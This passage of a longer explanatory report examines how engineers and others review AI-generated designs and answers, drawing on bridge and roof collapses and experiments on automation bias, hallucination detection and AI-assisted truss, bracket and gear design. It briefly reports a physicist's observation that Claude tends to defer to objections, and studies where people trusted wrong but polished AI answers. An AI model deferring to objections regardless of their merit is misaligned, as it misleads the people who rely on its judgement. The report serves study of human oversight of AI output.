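The bridge was a concrete truss, a structure in which diagonal and vertical members carry loads between an upper and a lower part. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause of the collapse was load and capacity calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers. The errors affected the region where members 11 and 12 met and joined the bridge deck. ENR's *Final Collapse Report Details Miami Bridge Team's Failures* reports that the design underestimated the loads the structure had to resist.

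Errors in calculated load and strength can compound each other. For example, suppose a calculation gives two thirds of the true load on a connection and one and a half times its true strength. The connection may appear just strong enough when the actual load is 2.25 times its strength. A reviewer therefore has to check both the load and the strength.

Louis Berger, the engineering firm that carried out the peer review, did not detect the errors. The NTSB called the review inadequate and named it as a contributing cause. Global Construction Review reports that the firm did not meet the Florida Department of Transportation's standards for conducting an independent peer review. FIGG, whose work was being checked, had itself hired Louis Berger, according to a summary of the project's contracts by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

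Having no part in the original design helps a reviewer question its assumptions, but to find errors the reviewer also needs to understand the type of structure and examine the critical connections. A reviewing firm hired by the designer may find it harder to demand expensive changes, although the NTSB did not say in its statement of probable cause that this happened before the Miami bridge collapse.

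The collapse cannot show how often peer reviews fail, because investigators examine the reviews that precede a disaster, while a review that finds an error usually leads to a corrected drawing and attracts no attention. The case does show that a second firm's approval does not prove that anyone has found the serious errors.

The builders also had a warning after the review, when cracks appeared in the region with the faulty calculations before the bridge fell. ENR quotes the NTSB's finding that a FIGG employee took seven photographs of the cracks and that the engineer of record, who was responsible for the design, did not look at the photographs before, during or after a meeting about the bridge. At that meeting, he said the cracks looked more significant in person than in photographs. According to the NTSB, he failed to recognize what the cracks meant and did not get an independent review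 of the plan for dealing with them.

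## How machine output changes human checking

The firm that reviewed the Miami bridge was checking other engineers' work. When a machine produces the design, the reviewer's opinion of the machine can also affect how closely the reviewer looks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or leave it unchecked, when other available information shows it is wrong. Most experiments on it come from fields like aviation, medicine and data checking, so how useful each one is here depends on how closely its task resembles design review.

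### Acting on a wrong output and missing what it leaves out

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. An example is an engineer who approves the undersized beam from the earlier example although the drawings show ends that can tilt. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when an engineer looks only at the thin walls that an automated check has flagged and misses a loose gear.

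Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, while in the strong form they see it and follow the machine anyway. The usual explanation for the weak form is that people are saving effort. To check a support condition, an engineer has to find the connection detail and work out how it moves, while the generated model already contains an answer. The strong form suggests too much trust in the machine. A finished design is a very specific recommendation, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis.

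An engineer's trust in a generator can grow faster than the evidence justifies. If 10% of a generator's designs were flawed, an engineer would still have a 12% chance of receiving 20 correct designs in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The engineer may also count designs with undetected flaws as correct, which increases trust and makes later errors easier to miss.

A reviewer who misses an error in machine output might have missed it in a colleague's work too, so a missed error is not always a sign of automation bias. Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people fail to notice what a computer has missed. To isolate the machine's effect, an experiment needs a comparison group that does the same task without the machine or believes a person produced the output.

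### The cockpit experiments

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied an engine shutdown in a flight simulator. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, even though cockpit instruments contradicted it. They report the same error among 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. This suggests that the automated checklist accounted for about two thirds of the errors in the group that used it.

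The pilots faced an emergency and had to act quickly, whereas an engineer can usually put a calculation aside and return to it. Engineers can face a similar conflict between a clear recommendation and contradictory evidence, but the 75% figure is weak evidence of how often they would approve a flawed design.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later tested 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the students who relied only on their instruments responded far more reliably than those with the aid. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* also compares identical events with and without an aid, and attributes omission errors to the aid's presence rather than to general complacency. However, it finds that the aid modestly improved performance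 when it worked properly.

Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose people respond correctly to 90% of events without an aid, 94% when the aid works and 60% when it fails. The aid raises accuracy by 4 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 30 when it fails, so it improves average accuracy as long as it fails on fewer than about 12% of events. That average treats all errors as equally serious. In structural work, one missed flaw in a main beam could outweigh many small improvements elsewhere.

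In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues examined whether making pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable for their performance would reduce errors from relying on the automation. The imposed accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

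Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember instrument readings that would have supported their decision but had not been there. An engineer could likewise sincerely report seeing a connection detail that matched the model when the drawings showed no such detail. Flying is quite unlike reading drawings, but both depend on comparing automated output with other sources.

### Experience offers limited protection

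Radiologists who read mammograms resemble design reviewers because they examine finished images for faults that may be hard to see. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong recommendations from a decision-support system significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the system.

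Experience does not always help. In the 1998 cockpit study, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds complacency in both novices and experts when several tasks compete for their attention, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. A senior engineer may know better which results are unreasonable, but is also likely to be reviewing several projects at once.

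Radiologists look for a limited set of abnormalities in each image, but a structural reviewer has to compare calculations, drawings and site conditions, and the flaw can be a mismatch between them. The mammogram study is therefore a better guide to checking a layout by eye than to checking a full analysis.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof

Engineers relied too heavily on computer results long before generative AI. Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, collapsed under snow and ice. Several thousand people had left a basketball game there a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, and its designers had used a computer to analyse it.

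The engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates investigated the collapse. It found that the design underestimated the roof's own weight and that bars in the top layer had too little bracing. A slender bar under compression can buckle, which means that it suddenly bows sideways. For a bar whose ends can rotate, the load at which this happens is:

P = π²EI / L²

E and I are the same stiffness values as in the earlier deflection formula, and L is the length between points that cannot move sideways. If a calculation assumes a brace at the middle of a bar but the real brace does not hold it there, L doubles and the bar buckles at a quarter of the calculated load. As in the earlier beam example, a correct formula gives a dangerous answer because the model differs from the structure.

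During construction, the roof sagged about twice as much as the computer analysis had predicted, but the engineers treated the difference as an acceptable inaccuracy in the calculations. This resembles strong automation bias, because they knew about the measurement that contradicted the analysis.

No experiment in this field comes closer than this collapse to the decisions that structural engineers make, but a single case is not enough to establish why these engineers decided as they did. They might have dismissed the measurement even if the prediction had come from a hand calculation. The program also analysed a roof that people had designed, whereas a generative model can supply the geometry, the assumptions and the result together.

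### Checking values extracted by an AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest recent experiments on checking AI output. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, which let them control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

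How often people found an error depended strongly on its type:

| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Value taken from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules stayed on screen throughout. They required, for example, that a value cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. To find the third type of error, participants had to understand what the number meant, not just locate it in the table. Structural checks differ in the same way. Comparing a load with a building code table is mostly matching numbers, while noticing that a beam formula assumes the wrong supports requires understanding the structure.

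Each percentage comes from very few tables, and some tables were harder than others, so the percentages are not general detection rates for these types of error. Every participant also saw suggestions presented as AI output. Because no group checked the same values presented as a person's work, the experiment cannot show whether the AI label contributed to the 31%.

One experiment tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half of the participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong values but rejecting fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that included the participants' characteristics. An engineer who rejects a design usually has to do much more than type a number,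 such as explain the fault and check a revised version.

Accuracy also varied with attitudes to AI and automation, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week before the task. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong values than sceptics did. Sceptics rejected more correct values but found enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. However, the task had four wrong values in seven tables, so suspicion was justified unusually often. If only one value in a hundred had been wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections could have outweighed the extra errors they found.

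Like one part of design review, the task involved checking stated values against a source and a set of rules. The participants were online workers who spent less than a minute on a typical table, and their mistakes would not hurt anyone. A professional engineer should do better on familiar rules, but the experiment did not measure how much better.

### Adopting a wrong suggestion

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people and an AI model do better together than either does alone, using questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and signs of deception. Before any assistance, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer from the human participants was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even people who had not seen the model's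 answer would have corrected fewer than a third of its errors.

The researchers then gave 46 people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence. The next table gives the accuracy of individual responses to 122 of these questions.

| | Without suggestions | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer correct (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
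| Model's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the model was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Of those adopted answers, 22% were correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was not. If so, about 48% of responses to these questions repeated a wrong suggestion (0.61 × 0.78).

That is still a high rate, but the suggestions did not necessarily cause all of those errors. The questions were hard, and participants without suggestions scored 5.3 percentage points lower on them, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance because suggestions helped significantly only when the model was right. The results are equally consistent with people being unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones on unfamiliar subjects.

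The harm is clearer on individual questions. On 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong, most unaided participants answered correctly, but most of those who saw the suggestions did not. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they were easy to verify, for example by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. They did harm on tedious questions, where people seemed to use them as a shortcut. Engineers can quickly verify that a bracket has four bolt holes, but tracing every load in a building to the ground is slow, and accepting a finished model is a tempting shortcut.

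This task resembles design review less than the emissions task does, because participants had to produce answers outside their expertise rather than approve or reject work in their own field. The study also used a single model, and only on questions that were difficult for it.

### The same error with a human or an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether an AI label itself changes how experts check. The researchers gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10 and randomly told them that either a colleague or an AI system had assigned it. The grade was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where the student deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student deserved a 2. The teachers saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct, then chose their own grade.

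When the grade of 5 was too harsh, a teacher who left it unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair grade. Teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if they thought the grade came from a colleague and 1.58 points away if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. Most of the remaining error was therefore present whether teachers thought the grade came from a colleague or an AI.

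When the grade was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

The lenient grade is more like a plausible flaw, because both make the work seem better than it is. The harsh grade is more like an automated check that wrongly fails a sound beam. The pattern can't be assumed to carry over to engineering, but if it did, an AI label would do more to preserve unnecessary rejections than to hide dangerous designs.

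Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague.

As in design review, the professionals in the experiment revise a finished judgement in their own field and know who supposedly made it. But the list practically gave them the right answer, whereas design reviewers have to work out for themselves which parts are wrong. That could make design reviewers either more dependent on the machine or more careful.

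### When errors become rare

Better generators could make reviewers less careful. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes how Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some recruiters had no AI, while others had one they knew was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Those with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. The 75% group spent more time on each application and did not automatically choose the candidate the AI recommended.

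A better generator can lead to more flawed designs being built if reviewers check less carefully and their detection rate falls far enough. For example, if 25% of a generator's designs are flawed and the reviewer catches 60% of those, 10% of all designs are flawed and still go to fabrication. If a better generator has a flaw rate of 15% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of the flawed designs, the figure rises to 12%. With a flaw rate of 1%, however, it would be only 1% even if the reviewer approved everything.

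The recruiters' work resembles that of an engineer who reviews a long series of similar generated parts. But an engineer rarely knows how accurate the generator is on that type of part, and a recruiter cannot use an independent calculation to determine whether a recommendation about a résumé is right.

People may also overlook errors because the errors are rare, regardless of how much they trust the machine. Studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Searchers tend to stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target.

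A simple model shows how the demand for stronger evidence reduces detection. Suppose a reviewer gives each design a suspicion score. Correct designs score 0 on average and flawed ones 2, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects every design above a threshold t. With a flaw rate of p, the threshold that gives the fewest wrong decisions is:

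t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

| Flaw rate | Threshold | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Flawed designs approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 17 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows and uses the flaw rate sensibly in each, yet the detection rate falls from 84% to 17%. Fewer flawed designs reach fabrication, but only because the generator produces fewer of them.

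The formula weights a missed flaw and a false rejection equally. If a missed flaw is 49 times as bad, the best threshold at a flaw rate of 2% returns to 1.00 and the detection rate rises back to 84%. The reviewer then finds about 17 of the 20 flawed designs in every 1,000, but also rejects about 156 of the 980 correct ones, which few offices would tolerate for long.

Visual search is most like checking a layout or rendering by eye, as with the misplaced shear wall. It is less like reviewing a calculation, because a luggage screener knows what a weapon looks like and decides within seconds. Even so, experiments with many errors probably overstate how well reviewers would check the output of a reliable generator. In Beck and colleagues' study, more than half of the scored values were wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

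### Distrust and results that showed no effect

People can also trust a machine too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms human judgement. In their study of how experienced tutors and novices use AI advice, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore count accepted wrong suggestions separately from rejected correct ones. In design review, these errors correspond to false acceptance and false rejection.

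In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how errors affect people's willingness to use a generative tool. They showed 577 American adults ten AI attempts to draw diagrams of connected boxes. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

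Participants bid an average of $0.27 for the chance to use the tool after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If they had expected the same success rate on the new diagrams, that chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They therefore undervalued the most reliable tool by $0.18 and the least reliable one by $0.04. Some of this may be ordinary caution. Participants also had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

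Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to damage trust more than errors on complex ones, but average bids afterward did not differ significantly ($0.23 and $0.25, respectively). Language models can also fail on easy engineering problems, such as the beam with a load directly over its support, and an engineer who sees such a failure may not become much more suspicious of the tool's other work. But the experiment measured whether people wanted to use a tool, not whether they could find its errors, so it is only loosely related to design review.

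Beck and colleagues also varied the first three values, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Both groups checked the next seven about equally well. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy either, perhaps because participants were limited by their understanding rather than their effort.

The first of these results seems to conflict with the finding that bids were lower after more errors. One possible reason is that participants in the diagram study saw a summary of the tool's failures before they bid, while those in the emissions study had to form their own impression. Three tables also provide little experience for forming a habit. An engineer who has approved generated designs for a year has far more, and neither experiment lasted long enough to measure the habits that might result.

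AI assistance does not always change the quality of checking by much. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, had teams assess whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams working without AI. This task resembles an independent design check, because the teams had to examine someone else's analysis in detail. However, people had produced the work being checked, whereas a reviewer of a generated design has to check an AI's work.

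## Tests of people reviewing AI-generated engineering work

A few studies have tested people with engineering training on AI-generated or AI-recommended engineering work, with tasks ranging from multiple-choice physics questions to gear trains and concrete beams. These tasks are closer to design review than grading exercises or checking emissions tables are, but most of the participants were students.

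### Four solutions to physics questions

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca of Duke University (2026) tested whether engineering students notice when an AI's answer is wrong. They first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard physics tests, asking each question 100 times. The model was right in 76% of runs on 20 mechanics questions and 57% of runs on 26 electricity and magnetism questions.

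Many of the model's errors were consistent. On two mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. Asking the model again is therefore a poor way to check its answers.

The researchers then showed 38 students four questions, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a short justification. Two of the answers were wrong. All the students had studied or were studying at least one of the two subjects. They had to decide whether each answer was correct without using AI tools.

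| Question | GPT-5.1's answer | Accepted by | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 (5.3%) | 36 (94.7%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 (10.5%) | 34 (89.5%) |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 (89.5%) | 4 (10.5%) |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 (68.4%) | 12 (31.6%) |

Students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (a false acceptance rate of 7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (a false rejection rate of 21.1%). One passage in the paper's results says students were less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones, but these counts and the paper's own discussion section contradict it.

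Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from one question. On the other three questions, 5% to 11% of students made a mistake, so the study is weak evidence that students are generally too suspicious of AI.

Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025, where ρ = −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score covers all four questions, and most mistakes were rejections of correct answers. Frequent users may therefore have rejected more correct answers rather than accepted more wrong ones. Students who were more confident that they could detect hallucinations also tended to score lower, but that result could be due to chance (ρ = −0.301, p = 0.066).

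### Why the 7.9% does not transfer to design review

A student can check an AI's answer to a short physics question by solving it independently, but an engineer rarely has time to do the same for a whole building. The survey also asked directly whether each answer was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. An engineer reviewing the output of a reliable generator has much less reason to expect an error.

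These differences suggest that engineers would miss a larger share of flaws than the students did. But engineers know more than students and are responsible for what they approve. The study included no professionals, so it cannot show how much that knowledge and responsibility would help.

Even if the rates did transfer, false rejections would be a problem. In the earlier example of 200 designs, 40 of them flawed, a reviewer with the students' error rates would approve about 3 flawed designs and reject about 34 correct ones, so nearly half of the rejections would be mistaken.

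Deutsch and Oca cite *Is Stack Overflow obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), which examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from a programming forum. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases, about five times the false acceptance rate at Duke. Participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because of their clarity and professional tone.

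A generated analysis script is more like a programming answer than a multiple-choice answer, because an error can be in any line and the surrounding explanation can make it look right. But the two studies used different models, subjects and participants, so answer length may explain only part of the difference. Running the code is also a better test of a programming answer than of a structural script, because a programmer can see whether the code does what the question asked.

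### Choosing between jet engine brackets

*Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) used 381 real designs for a bracket that supports a jet engine during handling, all taken from a public redesign competition. In each of 30 trials, participants chose the better of two brackets. They could rotate 3D models of both, see how each deformed under load, and compare their masses and maximum displacements. Some participants also had to consider manufacturing time.

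A simulated AI recommended one bracket in each pair. Its advice was right in 15 trials and wrong in six. In the other nine, the two brackets were about equally good and the recommendation was arbitrary. The researchers decided which bracket was better by ranking all the brackets. They gave the top rank to those that no other bracket matched or beat on every measure, then repeated the process with the rest.

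| What participants compared | Wrong advice rejected (median) | Right advice followed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass and movement | 83% | 73% |
| Mass, movement and manufacturing time | 67% | 76% |
| The same three, with an example to explain the advice | 83% | 73% |

Each participant received six wrong recommendations and typically followed one or two. That is a higher false acceptance rate than at Duke, but participants also rejected about a quarter of the right advice. The examples made no clear difference. The 67% and 83% in the last two rows differ by only one recommendation out of six.

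When the brackets were equally good, participants who compared only mass and movement followed the arbitrary advice 78% of the time. This suggests that people rely on a recommendation when they have no clear reason to prefer either option. But the effect disappeared when participants also compared manufacturing time, with medians of 45% and 44%, although the extra criterion should have made the choice harder.

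In this experiment, advice counted as wrong if it recommended the lower-ranked bracket, which was not necessarily unsafe. Participants often rejected a lighter bracket that moved more under load, even when it ranked higher. Some of the choices counted as errors may therefore reflect a sensible preference for stiffness. The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show how many choices the recommendations changed.

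The participants were mostly students, and only five of the 90 were working professionals. Their task was also easier than design review in one way, because the analysis results they saw were reliable, unlike those in the earlier beam example. A reviewer may also have only one design to look at, with no alternative to make its weaknesses easier to see.

### Accepting the top suggestion

*Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ten people working with GearFormer, an AI model that designs gear trains. A gear train is a set of gears and shafts that changes the speed or direction of rotation. Two participants had designed gear trains and had more than ten years of industry experience with CAD. The other eight had three to ten years of design and CAD experience.

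The participants had to find the cheapest gear train for a model wind turbine that met requirements such as speed ratio and output shaft position. They used two versions of the software for ten minutes each. One generated complete designs and used a simulator to discard any with colliding or incompatible parts. The other suggested one part at a time, with a percentage next to each possible position.

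Some participants simply took the top suggestion in the step-by-step version. One said they knew little about gears and would trust the AI. One of the two experienced designers also took the top suggestion, and when the model gave every position the same percentage, he became frustrated rather than using his own judgement. But he did pass over one top suggestion that he thought would make the design too complicated.

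Ataei and colleagues reported this as an observation and did not measure how often it happened. Accepting a top suggestion is also not necessarily an error, since the suggestion may be good. Still, the observation fits the evidence from cockpits and radiology that experience offers only limited protection against automation bias.

The percentages are the model's probabilities for each placement and don't measure whether the gears are strong enough. The other experienced designer said he had "zero confidence" that the gears could transmit the required torque, or turning force, because the software did not give their load ratings. A gear train could therefore meet every requirement on screen and still have teeth that would break.

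Only three participants found a design that met all the requirements with the first version of the software, and one did with the step-by-step version. Participants' average confidence in their designs was 3.5 out of 5 with the first version and 3.1 with the step-by-step version. These ratings seem high for so few successes, although participants may have known that their designs fell short, because the screen showed how far each one was from its targets.

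### Designing trusses with AI advice

*A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI advice leads to better truss designs. The researchers gave design teams a deep-learning assistant and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The assistant helped weaker teams before the change but hurt stronger teams throughout.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes a similar pattern in tests with truss bridges and attributes the stronger teams' losses to mental overload and misplaced confidence. It probably refers to the same research, so it is not independent confirmation. The pattern matters for design review because a firm would normally give its hardest checks to its strongest engineers. However, a team can produce a worse truss by losing time weighing suggestions as well as by accepting bad ones.

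AI assistance helped designers in other experiments. Nandy and colleagues cite a drone design study by Song and colleagues (2022) in which it improved the designs of both experts and non-experts. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* finds that AI with a suitable interface improved coordination and communication within teams.

In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) asked 100 mechanical engineering students, working individually rather than in teams, to make a series of trusses stronger for their weight. For each truss, a student first chose a change, then saw the AI's suggestion and either accepted it or made a different change. Over the 20 problems in the analysis, the AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% for the rest.

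The task was hard for the students, whose average scores imply that at most about a third of their own first choices improved the truss. Students with the better AI would therefore have been right to accept nearly all of its advice, while those with the worse AI had to recognize bad advice on problems they often could not solve themselves.

More competent students did not accept significantly fewer suggestions from either AI. Among students who used the worse AI, the more competent ones had higher final scores (ρ = 0.33), and less self-confident students tended to accept more of its suggestions. Self-confidence in this group was mostly unrelated to competence, so a student's willingness to overrule the AI was a poor sign of skill. These correlations do not measure how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

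After every decision, the students learned whether their change had helped. Structural engineers rarely get feedback so quickly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that designers' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well, and that they often drew the wrong conclusions from the feedback they received.

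### Comparing AI calculations with real beams

In *AI as a Teaching and Learning Partner* (Wang, Wan and Zhou, 2026), 14 students at Marquette University compared AI calculations with the behaviour of three full-scale reinforced concrete beams, which they watched break in a laboratory. The first beam had little enough steel that it would stretch before the concrete crushed, which gives a visible warning. The second had so much steel that the concrete would crush first. The third was weak in shear, so it would fail suddenly along diagonal cracks.

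Three groups of students then used the course theory to calculate the load at which their beam should fail. They also asked an AI tool for the answer, first without guidance and then with corrections based on the theory. The table shows the failure loads, presumably in kips (thousands of pounds of force), although the paper labels them ksi, a unit of stress.

| Beam | Measured | Theory | AI without guidance | AI with guidance |
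|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little steel | 30.5 | 26.6 | 51 | 24.6 |
| Too much steel | 30 | 36.5 | 26 | 36.5 |
| Weak in shear | 19.5 | 17.0 | 15 | 17 |

The most dangerous answer was 51 kips for the beam with little steel. If an engineer divided that by a safety factor of 1.5, the allowable load would be 34 kips, but the real beam broke at 30.5 kips. The students got a much better answer after they supplied the correct formulas instead of leaving the method to the AI.

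For the beam that was weak in shear, the AI treated the problem as one of bending and did not properly consider shear. The failure load it predicted was lower than the load the beam actually carried, so the result looks safe. A reviewer who compared only the failure loads would miss that the beam would break suddenly.

The beam with too much steel shows the limits of checking against theory. The AI recognized the excess steel but kept using values from before it had done so. After the students corrected this, its answer rose from 26 to 36.5 kips and matched the theory. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, although the uncorrected answer was closer to the measured 30 kips and was safer because it was below that value.

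The students had already seen their beam fail, and the assignment required them to compare the results. The project shows that people can find and explain such errors when they have a measurement, but it does not give a detection rate. Reviewers usually don't have a measurement, because they have to decide before anyone has built the structure.

A larger teaching project at Penn State also suggests that it helps reviewers to have something to compare the AI's work with. In *Student Successes and Struggles when Adopting Text-based AI Activities* (Solnosky, 2026), students in two structural design courses used AI alongside their own calculations for beams, trusses and cross-sections. In a class of 60 students from outside structural engineering, 39% of the work on one stress problem involved blind copying. Even so, Solnosky attributed none of the errors in these assignments directly to AI,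 and no student relied only on the AI when its result differed from their own.

Students were less careful in an open-ended task, in which they had to propose a replacement for part of a deficient floor structure. The most common AI-related error was accepting illogical or irrelevant points in lists of advantages and disadvantages, which students could not check against a calculation. Students in both courses also often did not consider which edition of a building code the AI had used. A calculation based on an old edition can have correct arithmetic but use the wrong loads.

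### Confirmed errors and unconfirmed cases

Evidence that an AI caused a structural error has to show that the AI introduced the fault and that the fault is structural. The loose gear in GPT-6 Astra's gripper, described earlier, meets both conditions, and researchers found it before anyone built the gripper. The 51-kip prediction is also a confirmed AI error and is obviously dangerous, but nobody used it to design a beam. In both cases, people were studying the AI's work rather than approving it for construction.

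The cause is less clear in MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, which describes student teams that built small jet engines with AI assistance. One team had to stop its test when the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized. Too small a gap in the design could cause this, but so could inaccurate machining, poor assembly or parts expanding as they heat up. The seizure is therefore not a confirmed AI design error. The opinion piece mentioned earlier warns of hidden flaws in foundations and reinforcing steel but does not report an actual case.

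In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee*, Young (2026), a physicist, describes asking Anthropic's Claude to propose a complete detector for a future particle collider and then questioning each part of the proposal. Several major parts changed as a result. Nobody knows the right design for such a detector, so the example cannot show what share of the weaknesses he found. Young also says the model tends to defer, so a change after an objection does not prove that the objection was right.

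### The missing trial with practising engineers

None of these studies had practising engineers approve or reject complete AI-generated structures or CAD parts with known flaws. Such a trial would need realistic calculations and drawings, flaws like the wrong support condition in the earlier beam example, and enough correct designs to measure false rejections. It would also need a comparison group that believed a colleague had produced the same designs.

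The trial would also have to be large. Suppose engineers find 75% of the flaws when they think a colleague produced the design (p₁) and 60% when they think an AI did (p₂). A standard formula gives the number of flawed designs that each group would have to review for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

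n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.24) / 0.0225 ≈ 149

Each group would also have to review correct designs, and the total depends on the flaw rate:

| Flaw rate | Reviews needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 300 |
| 10% | about 1,500 |
| 2% | about 7,500 |

At two hours per review, a trial with two groups and a 10% flaw rate would take about 6,000 hours of engineers' time. The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent. If each engineer reviewed many designs, or many engineers reviewed the same ones, the trial would probably need to be larger.

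A flaw rate of 50% would reduce the time to about 1,200 hours. But the trial would then probably overstate how many flaws engineers find in ordinary work, because people miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

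## What automated checks remove and what reaches the reviewer

Software can reject some flawed designs before an engineer sees them. The checks usually start with whether the file opens and end with whether the design meets the building code. They change both the number and the kinds of flaws that reach the engineer. A wrong load or support is especially likely to get through, because most checks take the loads and supports from the model being checked.

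### Files that run and solids that are valid

Running a file catches misspelt commands, missing tables and references to members that do not exist. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested what happens when language models repair their files using only error messages. The 220 tasks were in MOOSE, an open-source finite element program for problems that combine physical processes such as heat and stress.

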